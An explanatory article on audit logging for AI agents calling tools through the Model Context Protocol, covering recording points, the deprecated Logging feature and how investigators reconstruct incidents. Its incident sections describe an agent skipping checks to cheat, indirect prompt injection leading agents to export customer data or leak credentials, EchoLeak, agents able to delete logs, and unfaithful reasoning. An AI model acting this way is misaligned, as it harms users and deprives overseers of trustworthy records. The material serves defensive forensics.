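# Standardised logging for AI agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol

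## How an agent calls a tool, and who can record the call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to call outside tools and read outside data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Before MCP, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool, such as an assistant and a calendar. With MCP, the owner of a tool writes one server that any application supporting the protocol can use.

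The protocol matters most for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model so it can choose again. Agents can send email, edit files and move money this way, often with little supervision. When an agent does damage, investigators depend on whatever records the parties to each call kept, and MCP defines no audit log that those parties must keep. The MCP project's own March 2026 roadmap lists audit trails among the problems companies face when they deploy the protocol.

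Those deployments are growing fast, though downloads are easier to count than use. In December 2025, Soria Parra (2025) reported in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* that the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, had over 97 million downloads a month. On 28 July 2026, when the current version of the specification came out, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion a month across its main SDKs. Both figures come from people with a stake in the protocol, and downloads don't measure use, since an automated job may download an SDK again each time it starts a new virtual machine. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August 2026 as in January, but doesn't give the number of calls for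 either month.

The tools have also become more consequential. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and separated those that read or analyse data from those that change something outside the model, such as a file, a mailbox or an account balance. Tools that change things rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from package downloads, which could be matched to 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A developer who installs a file server and only reads files with it therefore still adds to the 65%. The figure is decent evidence that developers now give agents the power to act, but weaker evidence of how often agents use that power.

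### The path of one call

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an AI assistant to cancel the duplicate invoice from Harlow Ltd. In MCP terms, the assistant is the host, the AI application that the user runs. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are examples. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains that the host creates a client for each server it connects to, and that each client is a component that handles the MCP traffic with its one server. The server is the program that offers the tools. Here, it is a small program that the finance team wrote to connect the assistant to the accounting database.

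The client first asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry holds a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is an agreed set of field names, meanings and formats. The host combines the lists from all its servers and sends them to the language model with the clerk's request. A server may change its list and may offer different tools to callers with different permissions, so an investigator cannot assume that today's tools are the ones the model could choose from when the clerk made the request.

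The model returns the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and the host controls whether the call goes ahead. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Not all hosts enforce this. Stein notes that users can configure Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to skip its permission prompts.

If the host goes ahead, the client sends a request in JSON-RPC 2.0, a plain-text format with which one program asks another to run something. Once an earlier call has found the invoice, the request to cancel it might look like this:

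```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "INV-2041", "reason": "duplicate" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "ledger-assistant", "version": "3.2" },
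      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6689ab02cd41e7f350-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The method `tools/call` marks this as a tool call, a request to run a named tool with given arguments. The arguments and the result make up the payload. The `id` lets the client match the response to the request. It must be unique only among the client's unanswered requests, so the client may reuse 7 once that request is answered, and other clients will use 7 too.

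The `_meta` block describes the request. It must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client may also supply its name, but the name is unchecked, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), which defines these fields, warns against relying on it for security decisions. The optional `traceparent` field carries a trace ID, here the long string that begins `7c1e`. A trace follows one task across several systems. Each step in a trace is called a span, and all the spans share the trace ID.

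The specification reserves no field in `_meta` for the clerk, the agent, or the conversation that led to the call. A remote server can often identify the caller from an access token in the web request. A local server takes its credentials from the environment it runs in.

The server checks the arguments, turns them into a database update and sends it under its own login. The database makes the change and confirms it. The server then puts the outcome into a response with the same `id` as the call, and the host passes the result to the model. The model writes the clerk an answer or requests another tool call. Several calls per user request are normal. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a user asks for help preparing for a meeting, which may set off calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive.

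A response with `isError` set to false means only that the server's code reported no failure. The response would look the same if that code had cancelled the wrong invoice. A server may also reply that it needs more input, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the request with the answer attached and a new `id`, so one cancellation produces two requests. If a local server crashes partway through a call, the client may resend the lost request to a new copy of the server, even if the first attempt had already reached the database.

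### Five places where a record can arise

A tool-call record is a log entry describing one tool call. Five parties along the call's path could write one, and each handles a different part of the call.

| Recording point | Can record | Cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Host, with its clients | The user's request, the tools on offer, the model's choice, any approval, the arguments, the returned result | What the server did with the call, what changed in the service |
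| Gateway (a proxy between clients and servers that can check, block and record calls) | Time, tool name, credentials presented; arguments and result if it reads message bodies | The user's request, calls to local servers, the work behind the server |
| Server | The arguments it received, the credentials, its own queries to the service, the result it returned | The user's request, the agent's calls to other servers |
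| Service behind the server | The operation as it ran, the login that ran it, the data before and after | That an agent asked for it, unless the server passes this on |
| Model provider | The text and tool descriptions that the host sent, the call that the model chose, the results that came back to the model | Whether the host ran the call; anything at all if the model runs on the user's own machine |

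The host has the most complete record of why a call happened, but often stores it in the least secure place. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) emphasises that agents on a laptop act with their user's privileges. An agent can therefore probably delete any log file that its user can delete.

Gateways gained a good deal from the July 2026 version. A remote call is an ordinary web request, and the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* now requires the client to copy the method and the tool's name into the request's headers. Previously, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, network equipment had to decrypt the request and parse the whole message to find the tool's name. It still has to decrypt, since the headers travel inside the same encrypted connection. As Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* points out, the headers give the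 operation and leave out who is asking. (Tigera sells network security products, but anyone can check this against the specification.)

A server's log is a good record of what the server did, but it contains little context for the calls. The same July release removed the protocol's session identifier, which servers could use to group a client's calls. Requests from unrelated conversations may now arrive interleaved on one connection, and the specification forbids servers from treating that connection as a conversation.

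The service behind the server holds the best evidence that something changed, but its records often can't show who asked for the change. Servers commonly reach a database through a service account, a shared login used by software. If the finance server logs in as `svc-invoices`, the database will show that `svc-invoices` cancelled INV-2041 at 14:02. The entry would be the same whichever of forty clerks had asked, or if a nightly clean-up job had done it.

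The model provider's log records the model's decision to call a tool, but it cannot show on its own that the call ran, because the host may block the call or the user may refuse it. Sometimes the host and the provider are the same company, as with ChatGPT, and that company can then record both sides of the exchange.

### Why a network gateway misses local servers

MCP has two official transports, the channels that carry its messages. Streamable HTTP connects a client to a remote server over the web, and a company can route that traffic through a gateway. The other, stdio, is for servers on the user's own machine. According to the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. The operating system passes these messages between the two programs, so there are no network packets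 or headers for a gateway elsewhere on the network to intercept.

The gateway may still detect an effect of the tool call. If a local server calls a web service on the agent's behalf, that connection crosses the network, but it doesn't carry the tool's name, the arguments or anything else that marks it as an agent's work. If the server edits a local file, no traffic crosses the network. Canale and Soulis describe a similar limit for network monitoring of agents in general, which detects an encrypted connection but cannot identify the process that opened it, and misses laptops that are off the corporate network.

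Local servers are common. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of these servers were outside the company's central inventory. Stein's download counts come from the two default package registries for distributing local servers and exclude remote servers. The rise from 27% to 65% therefore mostly describes local servers, whose calls a network gateway never handles.

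### Logs, and what an investigator wants from them

A diagnostic log holds messages that help developers find faults, and it need not be complete. A developer may log the start of a search but not its end, and may switch the log off in production. An audit log is a complete, protected record of who did what, when and with what authority. MCP's own log messages, which the July version deprecates, are diagnostic. Traces fall between the two. The MCP project's Python SDK produces them by default, and its documentation recommends them to developers who want to see every request with its duration and outcome. A trace is not an audit log if it lacks the user's identity or if somebody could alter it afterwards.

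Larger organisations copy their logs into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where a security team searches them. Logs with different schemas are harder to search. For example, if the host stores the tool's name under `tool` and the gateway stores it under `rpc_target`, a search on either field finds only part of the activity, so someone has to write a translation for each product.

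The security team uses all this in incident response, which usually follows the same stages. The team detects a problem, then scopes it by finding out which systems, data and accounts were affected. It contains the damage, for instance by revoking a credential, and removes the cause, such as an over-broad permission or a malicious instruction in a document the agent read. Then it recovers by restoring data and services, and reports to managers, customers or regulators. In practice the stages overlap. Scoping depends most on tool-call records. If an agent has cancelled three hundred invoices, the team needs to know which ones, at whose request, and whether the agent did anything else that afternoon.

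A team's records can be missing, incomplete or impossible to match. They may be missing because the finance server ran locally, its author logged nothing, and the host discarded the conversation when the clerk closed the window. They may be incomplete because a gateway logged `cancel_invoice` three hundred times without the arguments, so the entries all look the same. Even complete records can be impossible to match. For example, the host may have the clerk's words and a request numbered 7, while the database has a cancellation by `svc-invoices` at 14:02, but neither has a trace ID and four clerks were using the assistant at that minute. Writing more logs helps with missing records but not with records that share no identifier, which a team can collect for years before an incident reveals the problem.

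## What MCP itself says about logging

MCP has included a feature called Logging since its first version in November 2024, but the feature does not produce the audit log that an investigator needs. It lets a server send log messages to the client. In the first specification, the Model Context Protocol (2024) project gave each message a severity level, an optional name for the part of the program that wrote it, and whatever data the server's author chose to include. The format is still the same. While it cancels the duplicate invoice from Harlow Ltd, the finance server might send this:

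```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/message",
  "params": {
    "level": "warning",
    "logger": "invoices",
    "data": { "text": "Database slow to respond", "waited_ms": 4100 }
  }
}
```

MCP's eight log levels come from syslog, an older standard for system messages, and run from `debug` up to `emergency`. The client chooses the lowest level it wants to receive. Until July 2026 it did this with a separate request, `logging/setLevel`. Under the current version it adds a log level to the `_meta` block of each request, and the server must not send log messages about any request without a log level.

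### Why these messages are not an audit log

Every step in the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) is optional. The client decides whether to ask for messages, the server may then send some, and the client may save what arrives. No rule covers how long to keep them. The specification also recommends that servers limit the rate of their messages, so a server that follows this advice may drop messages if an agent cancels three hundred invoices in a minute.

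The levels are also poorly suited to recording actions. The specification's example of an `error` is a failed operation. If an agent successfully cancelled the wrong invoices, the server would log this as `info`, or at most `notice`, the level for normal but significant events. A client that asked for warnings and above would therefore receive nothing about it.

The message format also has no field for the user, the agent, the tool or the time. A server's developer could put some of these in the data, but the specification forbids personal identifying information, such as the clerk's name, in log messages. The message above doesn't include the number of the request it belongs to. Since July 2026 the server has had to send the message with the response to that request, but a client that saves it has to record the connection itself.

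An investigator also has to consider who wrote the messages and who holds them. The server writes them about its own work, so a faulty or malicious server can leave things out. If the client saves them on the user's laptop, the agent may be able to delete them.

These are sensible choices for a diagnostic feature, whose messages may appear on a user's screen. Saved messages are still worth asking for, because they may describe a fault that the tool's result left out. But they may stop when a company upgrades, because a client that relied on `logging/setLevel` receives no messages under the new version until it sends the new field. Connections that use the previous version keep the old behaviour. According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, developers can pin a client to that version, and they see a warning the first time they use the feature.

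### Why the maintainers deprecated Logging

The July 2026 version deprecates Logging, which means that the feature still works but new software shouldn't adopt it. The change came through SEP-2577, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026). A Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) is the document contributors use to propose a change to MCP. Van Gent argued that mature tools already handle logging better than a channel inside an application protocol can, and that the extra message types and levels make work for everyone who builds a client or server. The proposal also describes Roots, Sampling and Logging as having the weakest adoption for their complexity, but it offers evidence of low adoption only for Roots and Sampling.

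Van Gent suggested two replacements. A local server can write to standard error (stderr), a text stream separate from a program's main output. For structured records, developers can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, metrics and logs.

The argument is sound for diagnostic messages, because a developer looking for a fault gains little from a second logging system that works only inside MCP. But the proposal never mentions audit, and neither replacement supplies it. Servers write free text to stderr, and the host may discard it. OpenTelemetry standardises how software describes and sends a record, but developers still decide which events to record, and operators decide how long to keep them. OpenTelemetry is a better starting point for audit than MCP's Logging feature, mainly because it can move structured records off the laptop before anyone there can change them.

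Van Gent wrote that Logging has "minimal security implications". He was considering whether the feature gives attackers an opening, but a security team would also ask what evidence is lost when the feature is removed. Usually very little is lost, because the messages are weak evidence. The exception is a server run by another company. Suppose an outside accounting firm ran the invoice server. With Logging, the firm's messages reached the client, where the clerk's employer could save them. With OpenTelemetry, the firm would normally send its records to its own systems, and the employer would have to ask for them after an incident.

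Nobody has to migrate immediately. *Deprecated Features*, MCP's official register, gives the earliest removal as the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. The project is targeting releases on 30 March and 28 September 2027, so the September release is the first that could drop Logging. The maintainers would need a further proposal to remove it, and they may leave it longer. Software that uses an older version of the protocol would still have the feature after its removal.

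### Whether an audit feature is on the way

Some people in the project have asked for an audit standard. In their March 2026 roadmap, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol made "enterprise readiness" one of four priorities and listed audit trails first among the problems companies face. They said they had deliberately left it the least defined of the four because they wanted companies with these problems to help define the work. No working group for enterprise needs existed at the time. The maintainers expected most of the results to be extensions, which are optional additions outside the core specification, so that the basic protocol wouldn't become heavier for everyone else.

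That choice limits what an audit feature could do. A client and server use an extension only if both support it. An audit extension would help a company that controls both ends of a connection or can make logging a condition of buying a service, but an investigator would get nothing from a server whose operator hadn't adopted it.

A group has since formed, though with less power than a working group. For its first meeting, in May 2026, the organisers planned to spend half of the hour on participants' worst problems, with audit and compliance as one category, and to discuss whether to become a working group (Model Context Protocol, *MCP Enterprise Interest Group*, 2026). It is still an interest group. Under its charter, it may explore standard audit trail formats for tool calls, links to SIEM systems, and evidence for compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act, but it may not write SEPs.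 Its members can approve a recommendation if nobody objects within seven days, but the recommendation is not binding, and a working group has to turn it into a specification.

In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's list of accepted and final Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) included extensions for long-running tasks, events and user interfaces, but none for audit logging. An experimental audit extension could still exist, since working groups and interest groups can start one before they file a SEP.

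Two related efforts might eventually help. One is an interest group for financial firms, which intends to build extensions for compliance and auditability, according to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Financial Services Interest Group (FSIG)*. The other is a proposal for interceptors, pieces of code that examine requests and responses as they pass and could apply the same audit logging to every server. WorkOS, which sells login and access software to businesses, reported that contributors filed the proposal in November 2025 and that it was still a draft in August 2026, although it had gained its own working group.

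Audit is no longer a priority on the MCP roadmap. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers replaced the roadmap in August, they reported that most of the enterprise work had been delivered as improvements to authorisation, the rules for granting access. Audit is not among the five new priorities, nor is it a priority in the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap as updated on 16 November. Proposals outside the priorities wait longer and need stronger justification.

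The nearest priority is agent identity. The maintainers want a standard way for a server to recognise an agent that has its own identity, or that acts for a user who isn't present. They say many servers now rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. The hardest part of an audit record to reconstruct later is who was behind a request and with what authority. Better identity would let a server learn this, though the server would still have to write the record.

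Extensions don't have to wait for a new version of the specification, and they can move quickly when a group takes them on. In November the File Uploads Working Group published a rough definition of its extension after about a month of design work. Audit is harder, since firms disagree about what to record and who may read it. Even so, the present delay is probably due more to the lack of a group to write the proposal than to the release schedule.

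### How the July 2026 version changes the evidence

The July 2026 version changes what the parties to a call can record, though it adds no audit log. An investigator should first check which version each request used, because old and new software will both be in use for some time. The `_meta` block holds the version, and requests over Streamable HTTP now also include it in a header.

This version of MCP removed `Mcp-Session-Id`, a session identifier that let the finance server's log show that the search for the Harlow invoice and the invoice's cancellation came from the same session. Its removal makes the investigator's work harder, although the identifier never showed who the person was.

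Servers that need to remember something between calls now use explicit handles. In the example that the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers gave with the release candidate, a tool creates a shopping basket and returns a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument when it adds an item. According to a post published by the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), such handles make state auditable. This holds if the log includes arguments, because an investigator can then search for every call with the same `basket_id`, but the link is missing from a log that records only tool names. Many tools, including `cancel_invoice`, also have no use for a handle. And since a model can pass a handle on to a later step of its work, a shared handle shows that two calls concerned the same basket but not that they came from the same conversation.

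The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* now recommends that the client include its name in every request and that the server include its own in every result. Previously the client gave its name only once, when the session began, so an investigator needed the record of that opening exchange to interpret later calls. With the change, a single saved request can show which application made it, but including the names is optional and they are still unchecked.

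The new headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, are a clear improvement for investigators whose gateway doesn't read message bodies. A dishonest client might put a harmless tool name in the header and a different one in the body, but a server that follows the specification rejects such a request. The gateway may already have logged the request by then, so it also needs to log the response to show which calls the server accepted.

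A less prominent addition, `x-mcp-header`, may matter more. A server developer can mark a tool's argument with it, and the client then copies the argument's value into a header too. If the finance team marked `invoice_id`, a gateway that never reads message bodies could still tell three hundred cancellations apart. The team would have to choose carefully which arguments to mark, because headers often end up in ordinary web logs that many people can read.

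None of this applies to local servers. The maintainers plan to let them use the same web-style messages, but a network gateway still couldn't reach those messages.

**Repeated requests.** Under the previous version, a client whose connection broke could resume the stream and collect the response it had missed. Now the response is lost, and the client must send the request again under a new ID. This makes it harder for an investigator to count actions. If the connection fails just after the server has cancelled the invoice, the logs will hold two requests to cancel it, and the protocol has no required field that marks the second as a repeat of the first. With a payment tool, the second request might send the money again.

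Repeated calls are easier to trace when they follow a question from the server. When the client resends a call with the clerk's confirmation, it returns unchanged any `requestState` value that the server supplied. The server can put its own identifier in that value to connect the two requests in its log. The new version requires that a server ask such questions only while handling a client's request, so every confirmation belongs to a call that the user or agent started. The server can record the clerk's answer, but it must trust the client that the answer came from a person. The November roadmap mentions that proof of human presence may come into scope.

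**Long-running tasks.** Under the Tasks extension, which the same release introduced, a server can answer a tool call with a handle and do the work later, and the client uses the handle to collect the result. A log that covers only `tools/call` would then show that a job began but not how it ended, so investigators also need the later `tasks/get` exchanges. The extension's designers dropped the request that listed tasks because, without sessions, a server couldn't safely limit the list to the right client, so an investigator can't use the protocol to ask a server which tasks an agent started.

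**Trace context.** SEP-414, first filed in April 2025, specifies where a client puts trace identifiers. The specification now reserves three names in `_meta`: `traceparent`, for the trace ID; `tracestate`, for data specific to particular tracing products; and `baggage`, for other values that an application passes along. Some SDKs already did this, but a shared convention lets products from different companies look for the trace ID in the same place. If every party uses the convention, one trace can run from the host through the server to the systems behind it.

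This change helps an investigator more than any other in this version, because it addresses records that exist but share no identifier. It also works for local servers, since `_meta` is part of the message on both transports. A gateway that reads only headers will miss the `traceparent` value unless the client also sends it as a web header. A server can ignore `traceparent` and still follow the specification, so in the invoice case the database log will contain the trace ID only if the finance team's server passes it on.

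## Reconstructing what an agent did after an incident

Investigators usually start from the damage and work back to the agent. In an invented example, a company learns that somebody is selling its customer list. Its 30 salespeople all use an AI assistant connected to a remote MCP server, whose `export_customers` tool returns customer records as a file. The server reads the customer database through one service account, `svc-crm`. The database administrator finds 50 unexplained large reads of the customer table in the past fortnight, all logged under `svc-crm`. The security team has to work out whose agent was behind each read, and why.

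*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation to set out what a team needs to know after an incident. It describes three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes, such as overlooking part of a request, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. The paper also matches each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. A saved user prompt helps only with contextual factors, while the agent's actions, timestamps and written reasoning help with all three.

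OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a shorter list of log fields written for MCP. Its entry MCP08, *Lack of Audit and Telemetry* (2025), names seven essential fields: the time, agent, session, tool, parameters, a summary of the response and, "if applicable", the user. OWASP gives no evidence for this choice, and the entry's reference list is still a placeholder, so the seven fields are best treated as practitioners' advice on the minimum to log.

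Together with more recent forensic research, the two lists suggest eight questions, which a team would ask in roughly this order:

| Question | Fields that answer it | Who can supply them | Among OWASP's seven? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version acted? | Agent ID, versions of the host and the model, settings at the time | Host; model provider for the exact model | Agent ID only |
| For which person, and under what authority? | User ID, credential, permissions, any chain of delegation | Host for the user; server or login service for the credential | User ID, "if applicable" |
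| Which tool on which server? | Tool name, server name and version, tool definition | Host, gateway or server | Tool name only |
| With what arguments? | The arguments as sent | Host or server; a gateway that reads message bodies | Yes |
| What came back? | The result and any error | Server or host | A summary |
| What text in the model's input led to the call? | User's request, system prompt, documents and earlier tool results | Host; model provider | No |
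| What else did the agent reach? | An identifier shared by all the records of one task | Host for other calls; server and services for later effects | Session ID only |
| Did a check allow it? | The decision, the rule or person behind it, any refused attempts | Whichever of the host, gateway or server made the check | No |

### Who acted, and on whose authority

An agent's name doesn't show which version was running, and the same agent may behave differently after its model, instructions or tools change. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact version of the model and the system, and want developers to keep a log of changes. With such a log, the sales company could check whether the 50 reads began just after an update to the assistant.

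*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a host keeps. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and calls tools through its own format as well as through outside services. Gruber and Hilgert installed it in a virtual machine, made it perform a series of actions, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. OpenClaw kept old copies of its settings file, each containing the date of its last change, so an investigator can estimate which settings applied on a given day. It also recorded any change of model during a conversation.

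OpenClaw didn't explicitly log what the agent was able to do, so the researchers had to infer it from lists of tools in its runtime logs. Whenever OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. A responder who restarts OpenClaw two days after an incident would therefore destroy some of the evidence, so the first step on a suspect laptop should be to copy the disk.

Authority is harder to establish than identity. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that one party may choose an action, another request the task, a third hold the credentials and a fourth receive the request. In the sales company, the model chose to call `export_customers`, a salesperson requested the task, the MCP server held the database password, and the database ran the query.

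This separation creates what security researchers call the confused deputy problem. A junior salesperson may have no permission to download the whole customer list, but the server does, and an agent could get the server to use its own permission on her behalf. An investigator therefore needs to know both who the salesperson was and what she was allowed to do.

A valid access token shows that the salesperson let the assistant connect to the server, perhaps months earlier, but not that she asked for an export. According to *AI Identity* (2026), one of MCP's main weaknesses is that a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified it. *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure version of the protocol, would fill part of this gap by logging the user, the agent and every party in between that passed on authority.

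The chain of delegation matters most when one agent hands work to another. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves a helper agent's conversation in a separate file, where the main agent's instructions appear under the role `user`. An investigator who opened only that file would think a person had typed them. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, advises responders to start with the credential of the agent that acted and trace each delegation back to a human. It also suggests that organisations test themselves before an incident by picking any agent credential in use and checking whether the team can produce the whole chain within two minutes.

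### What the agent called, and what came back

Two servers may both offer a tool called `search`, so an investigator needs the server's name as well as the tool's to identify the tool. The investigator also needs the tool's definition as it stood on the day of the incident. OWASP's seven fields don't include the definition, but elsewhere in the same entry OWASP recommends logging the version of each tool's schema. Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep details of the tool's state before, during and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

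Missing arguments are the easiest gap in a log to overlook. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from actions that an auditor can recover. A log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the call without making it recoverable. The paper proposes measuring coverage as the share of actions that appear in the log, and recoverability as the share of required fields that survive for each action. Without the arguments, the sales company couldn't tell an export of 12 customers in Leeds from one of all 40,000.

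The two field lists differ on how much of a tool's result to log. OWASP asks for a summary, whereas Ezell and colleagues want developers to store complete inputs and outputs by default and keep them longer when an investigation begins. A summary such as "file returned, 2.9 MB" would help the team estimate the size of the leak but not identify which customers to warn.

The case for logging full results is stronger for tools that read outside material. Each result goes back to the model, so a malicious email in one may cause whatever the agent does next, and a summary would probably leave out the sentence responsible. Full results are also the most sensitive part of the log and the most expensive to store, so an organisation has to choose which ones to keep. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting incident reports while keeping the complete records for investigators. OWASP similarly prefers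 masking sensitive fields to switching off logging.

Two records of the same call are much more useful than one if they share an identifier, because investigators can compare them. OpenClaw's conversation file pairs each tool call with its result through a call ID, and its runtime log uses the same ID. Gruber and Hilgert note that if a call appears in the runtime log but not in the conversation file, somebody may have edited the conversation.

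### What led the agent to make the call

At the sales company, Priya Nair may have asked her assistant to export the customer list so that she could sell it. Or she may have asked it to summarise her morning's email, and one message may have contained a hidden instruction to export the list and send it to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. The call to `export_customers` could be identical in both cases, so investigators can't tell from a log of tool calls whether she was dishonest or the victim of an attack. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a coding agent reads a malicious bug report, leaks the developer's cloud credentials and deletes a project's history. Each step looks like a legitimate tool call in the logs.

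To explain why an agent made a tool call, an investigator needs the text that the model had received beforehand, but few records preserve all of it. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw doesn't save the complete input that it assembles for the model, which includes memory files and notes as well as the conversation. An investigator can recover older versions of those files if the agent read or changed them, since the conversation file holds the contents, but not if the user edited them directly. In long conversations, OpenClaw also replaces earlier text with a summary, so the investigator has to work out whether a malicious sentence was still in the input when the model chose the call.

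Rerunning the agent doesn't solve this. The researchers fixed every condition they could, but OpenClaw still behaved differently between runs. Given the same request for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or edit a notes file. If the security team gave Priya's emails to a fresh copy of the assistant and it exported nothing, that would be weak evidence that the emails were harmless.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an example incident in GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research summaries. A user complains that a summary contains false information. The log records the task, the research plan and the web pages visited, which is enough for an analyst to rule out tampered pages and facts that the model made up. The remaining explanation is a poisoned document in the user's knowledge base, which may contain hundreds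 of files. The log doesn't include the function calls that loaded these files, so the analyst searches the source code and finds 1,895 calls that could have let in outside content. The log helps to reduce these to 1,518, which the analyst would need hours to inspect by hand.

Because the program didn't log the file name, the analyst can tell the developers where to add a log line but can't tell the user which document to delete. Origin, a research tool, narrowed the search to a single correct candidate in each of eight test incidents. It needs the application's source code and some labels from its developers, and it covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. In many MCP assistants the model chooses the next step, so a team can't count on a tool like Origin to make up for a missing log field.

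**Agents that cite their sources.** One apparent remedy is to make the agent name the inputs behind each action. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful these citations are as evidence, using saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. Each agent had to list the inputs it relied on under short labels such as `in-3`. In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing `in-3`. The researchers gave the logs to two language models and asked them which record the agent had cited.

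Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, named the bill whether or not it had the table linking `in-3` to the bill. Without the table, that answer was only a good guess. In 28 of the 64 cases, the answer depended on the missing table, so Sonnet should have said that the evidence was insufficient. It named a source in 26 of them. Twenty-two of those answers matched the complete record, so someone who checked only for correct answers would have rated the work highly. Human examiners might be more cautious than Sonnet, and the agents in the study wrote citations only because the researchers told them to. Even so, a log that contains labels should also contain the table that explains them, which takes little effort to include.

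### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and researchers disagree about whether this belongs in an incident record. Ezell and colleagues say developers should keep it. They cite a test in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote that it would cheat by skipping a program's checks. They also discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. They couldn't tell from public information whether the model failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or recognised them and obeyed anyway, and they want the reasoning to settle such questions.

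SC Media advises against requiring a record of the agent's reasoning, because most commercial systems don't expose it. It recommends a "decision trace" instead, which lists what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. But the same guidance later asks for logs that capture why the agent made each decision, which is hard to reconcile with its advice against requiring reasoning. OWASP's seven fields don't include reasoning, though it separately recommends saving "context snapshots", which would hold the model's input.

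Gruber and Hilgert help resolve the disagreement because they checked what is saved to the user's disk. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's provider sends. For models such as Claude and Gemini, providers now send summaries along with an encrypted version that the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful. But a summary may leave out what drove the agent's choice, and models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers. Ezell and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation.

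The model's reasoning is therefore worth saving, but investigators have little basis for relying on it. If a summary mentions "the instructions in the supplier's email", the team knows which email to open first, and saving the summary adds little overhead. The email itself is the evidence, because the team can check whether it contains an instruction and whether it reached the model before the call, so the model's input is the better candidate for a required field. The harder question in EchoLeak is whether the model recognised the attack. Reasoning could answer that only if it were faithful, which nobody can confirm from the log.

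### What else the agent reached, and whether a check allowed it

Once the team knows that Priya's agent exported the list, it needs to find out what the agent did next. If the agent emailed the file through a different server, only the host is likely to have a record of both calls. Effects can also spread after the agent has finished. SC Media gives the example of an agent that changes a database record, which triggers automated workflows in other systems before anybody notices.

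OWASP's seven fields include a session ID to group related calls. Since the protocol no longer has a session identifier, a team following the list has to get a conversation ID from the host or use a trace ID instead. OWASP recommends tracing requests with OpenTelemetry elsewhere in the entry but doesn't list a trace ID as essential, so a developer who logs only the seven fields could end up with records that nobody can link.

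An investigator should also look for work that nobody requested at the time. OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs, which appear in the main conversation or in separate files, depending on the settings. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each action by how directly it came from the user: explicitly instructed, inferred from an ambiguous request, started by the agent itself, or impossible to determine. Recording "impossible to determine" when the evidence is inconclusive helps the sales company, because a manager may be about to discipline somebody based on the answer.

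The last question is whether any control had a chance to stop the call. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* quotes the MCP specification's statement that the protocol can't itself enforce consent, and reports that the US National Security Agency lists poor approval workflows and limited audit logging among the protocol's problems. A check may therefore happen in the host, a gateway or the server, or not at all. Whichever component makes the check has to record the result, but none of OWASP's seven fields is for that.

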